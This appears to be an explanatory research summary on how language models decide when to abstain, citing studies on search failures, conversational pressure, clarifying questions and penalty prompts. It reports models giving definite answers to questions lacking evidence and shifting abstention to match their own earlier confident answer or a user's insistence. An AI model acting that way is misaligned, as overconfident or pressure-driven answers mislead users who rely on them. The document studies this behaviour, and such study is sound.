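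Web search lets a model answer many questions it would otherwise have to decline, but models judge their own limits less well when the search fails. Pan and colleagues measured this judgment with the Refusal Index, which averaged 0.48 when models answered from memory, 0.32 when the supplied text lacked the answer, and 0.24 when documents contradicted each other.

The wording of a conversation can affect abstention as much as the evidence does. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models evidence that neither supported nor contradicted a claim. Gemma abstained 32 percentage points less often when the conversation already contained a confident answer from the assistant, and gpt-oss abstained 41 points more often when the user insisted on the claim. The gpt-oss increase may come partly from how the request was phrased, because the user asked for confirmation and the graders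 counted "I can't confirm that" as abstention.

**Clarifying questions** help when the user has left something out, but they can't supply a fact the model never learned. Evidence suggests that models ask too rarely. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models tended to give definite answers to questions with missing evidence or false assumptions. On MediQ, a set of medical questions that omit necessary patient details, some models almost never abstained.

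Users can't yet reliably set a model's threshold for abstaining by stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 frontier models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions, even at the highest penalty, and their error rates hardly changed.

A service could apply the user's threshold outside the model instead. Mohamadi and colleagues sent logic puzzles to their most cautious model first and passed each abstention to a less cautious one. This reached 88.1% accuracy with an average of 2.2 attempts per puzzle. A user who wanted more certainty could stop the process earlier. Asking one model again whenever it abstained raised its accuracy from 77.5% to 92.5%. A new attempt can find a solution to a puzzle that the first one missed, but it is much less likely to help with a fact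 the model never learned, such as who played the harmonica.
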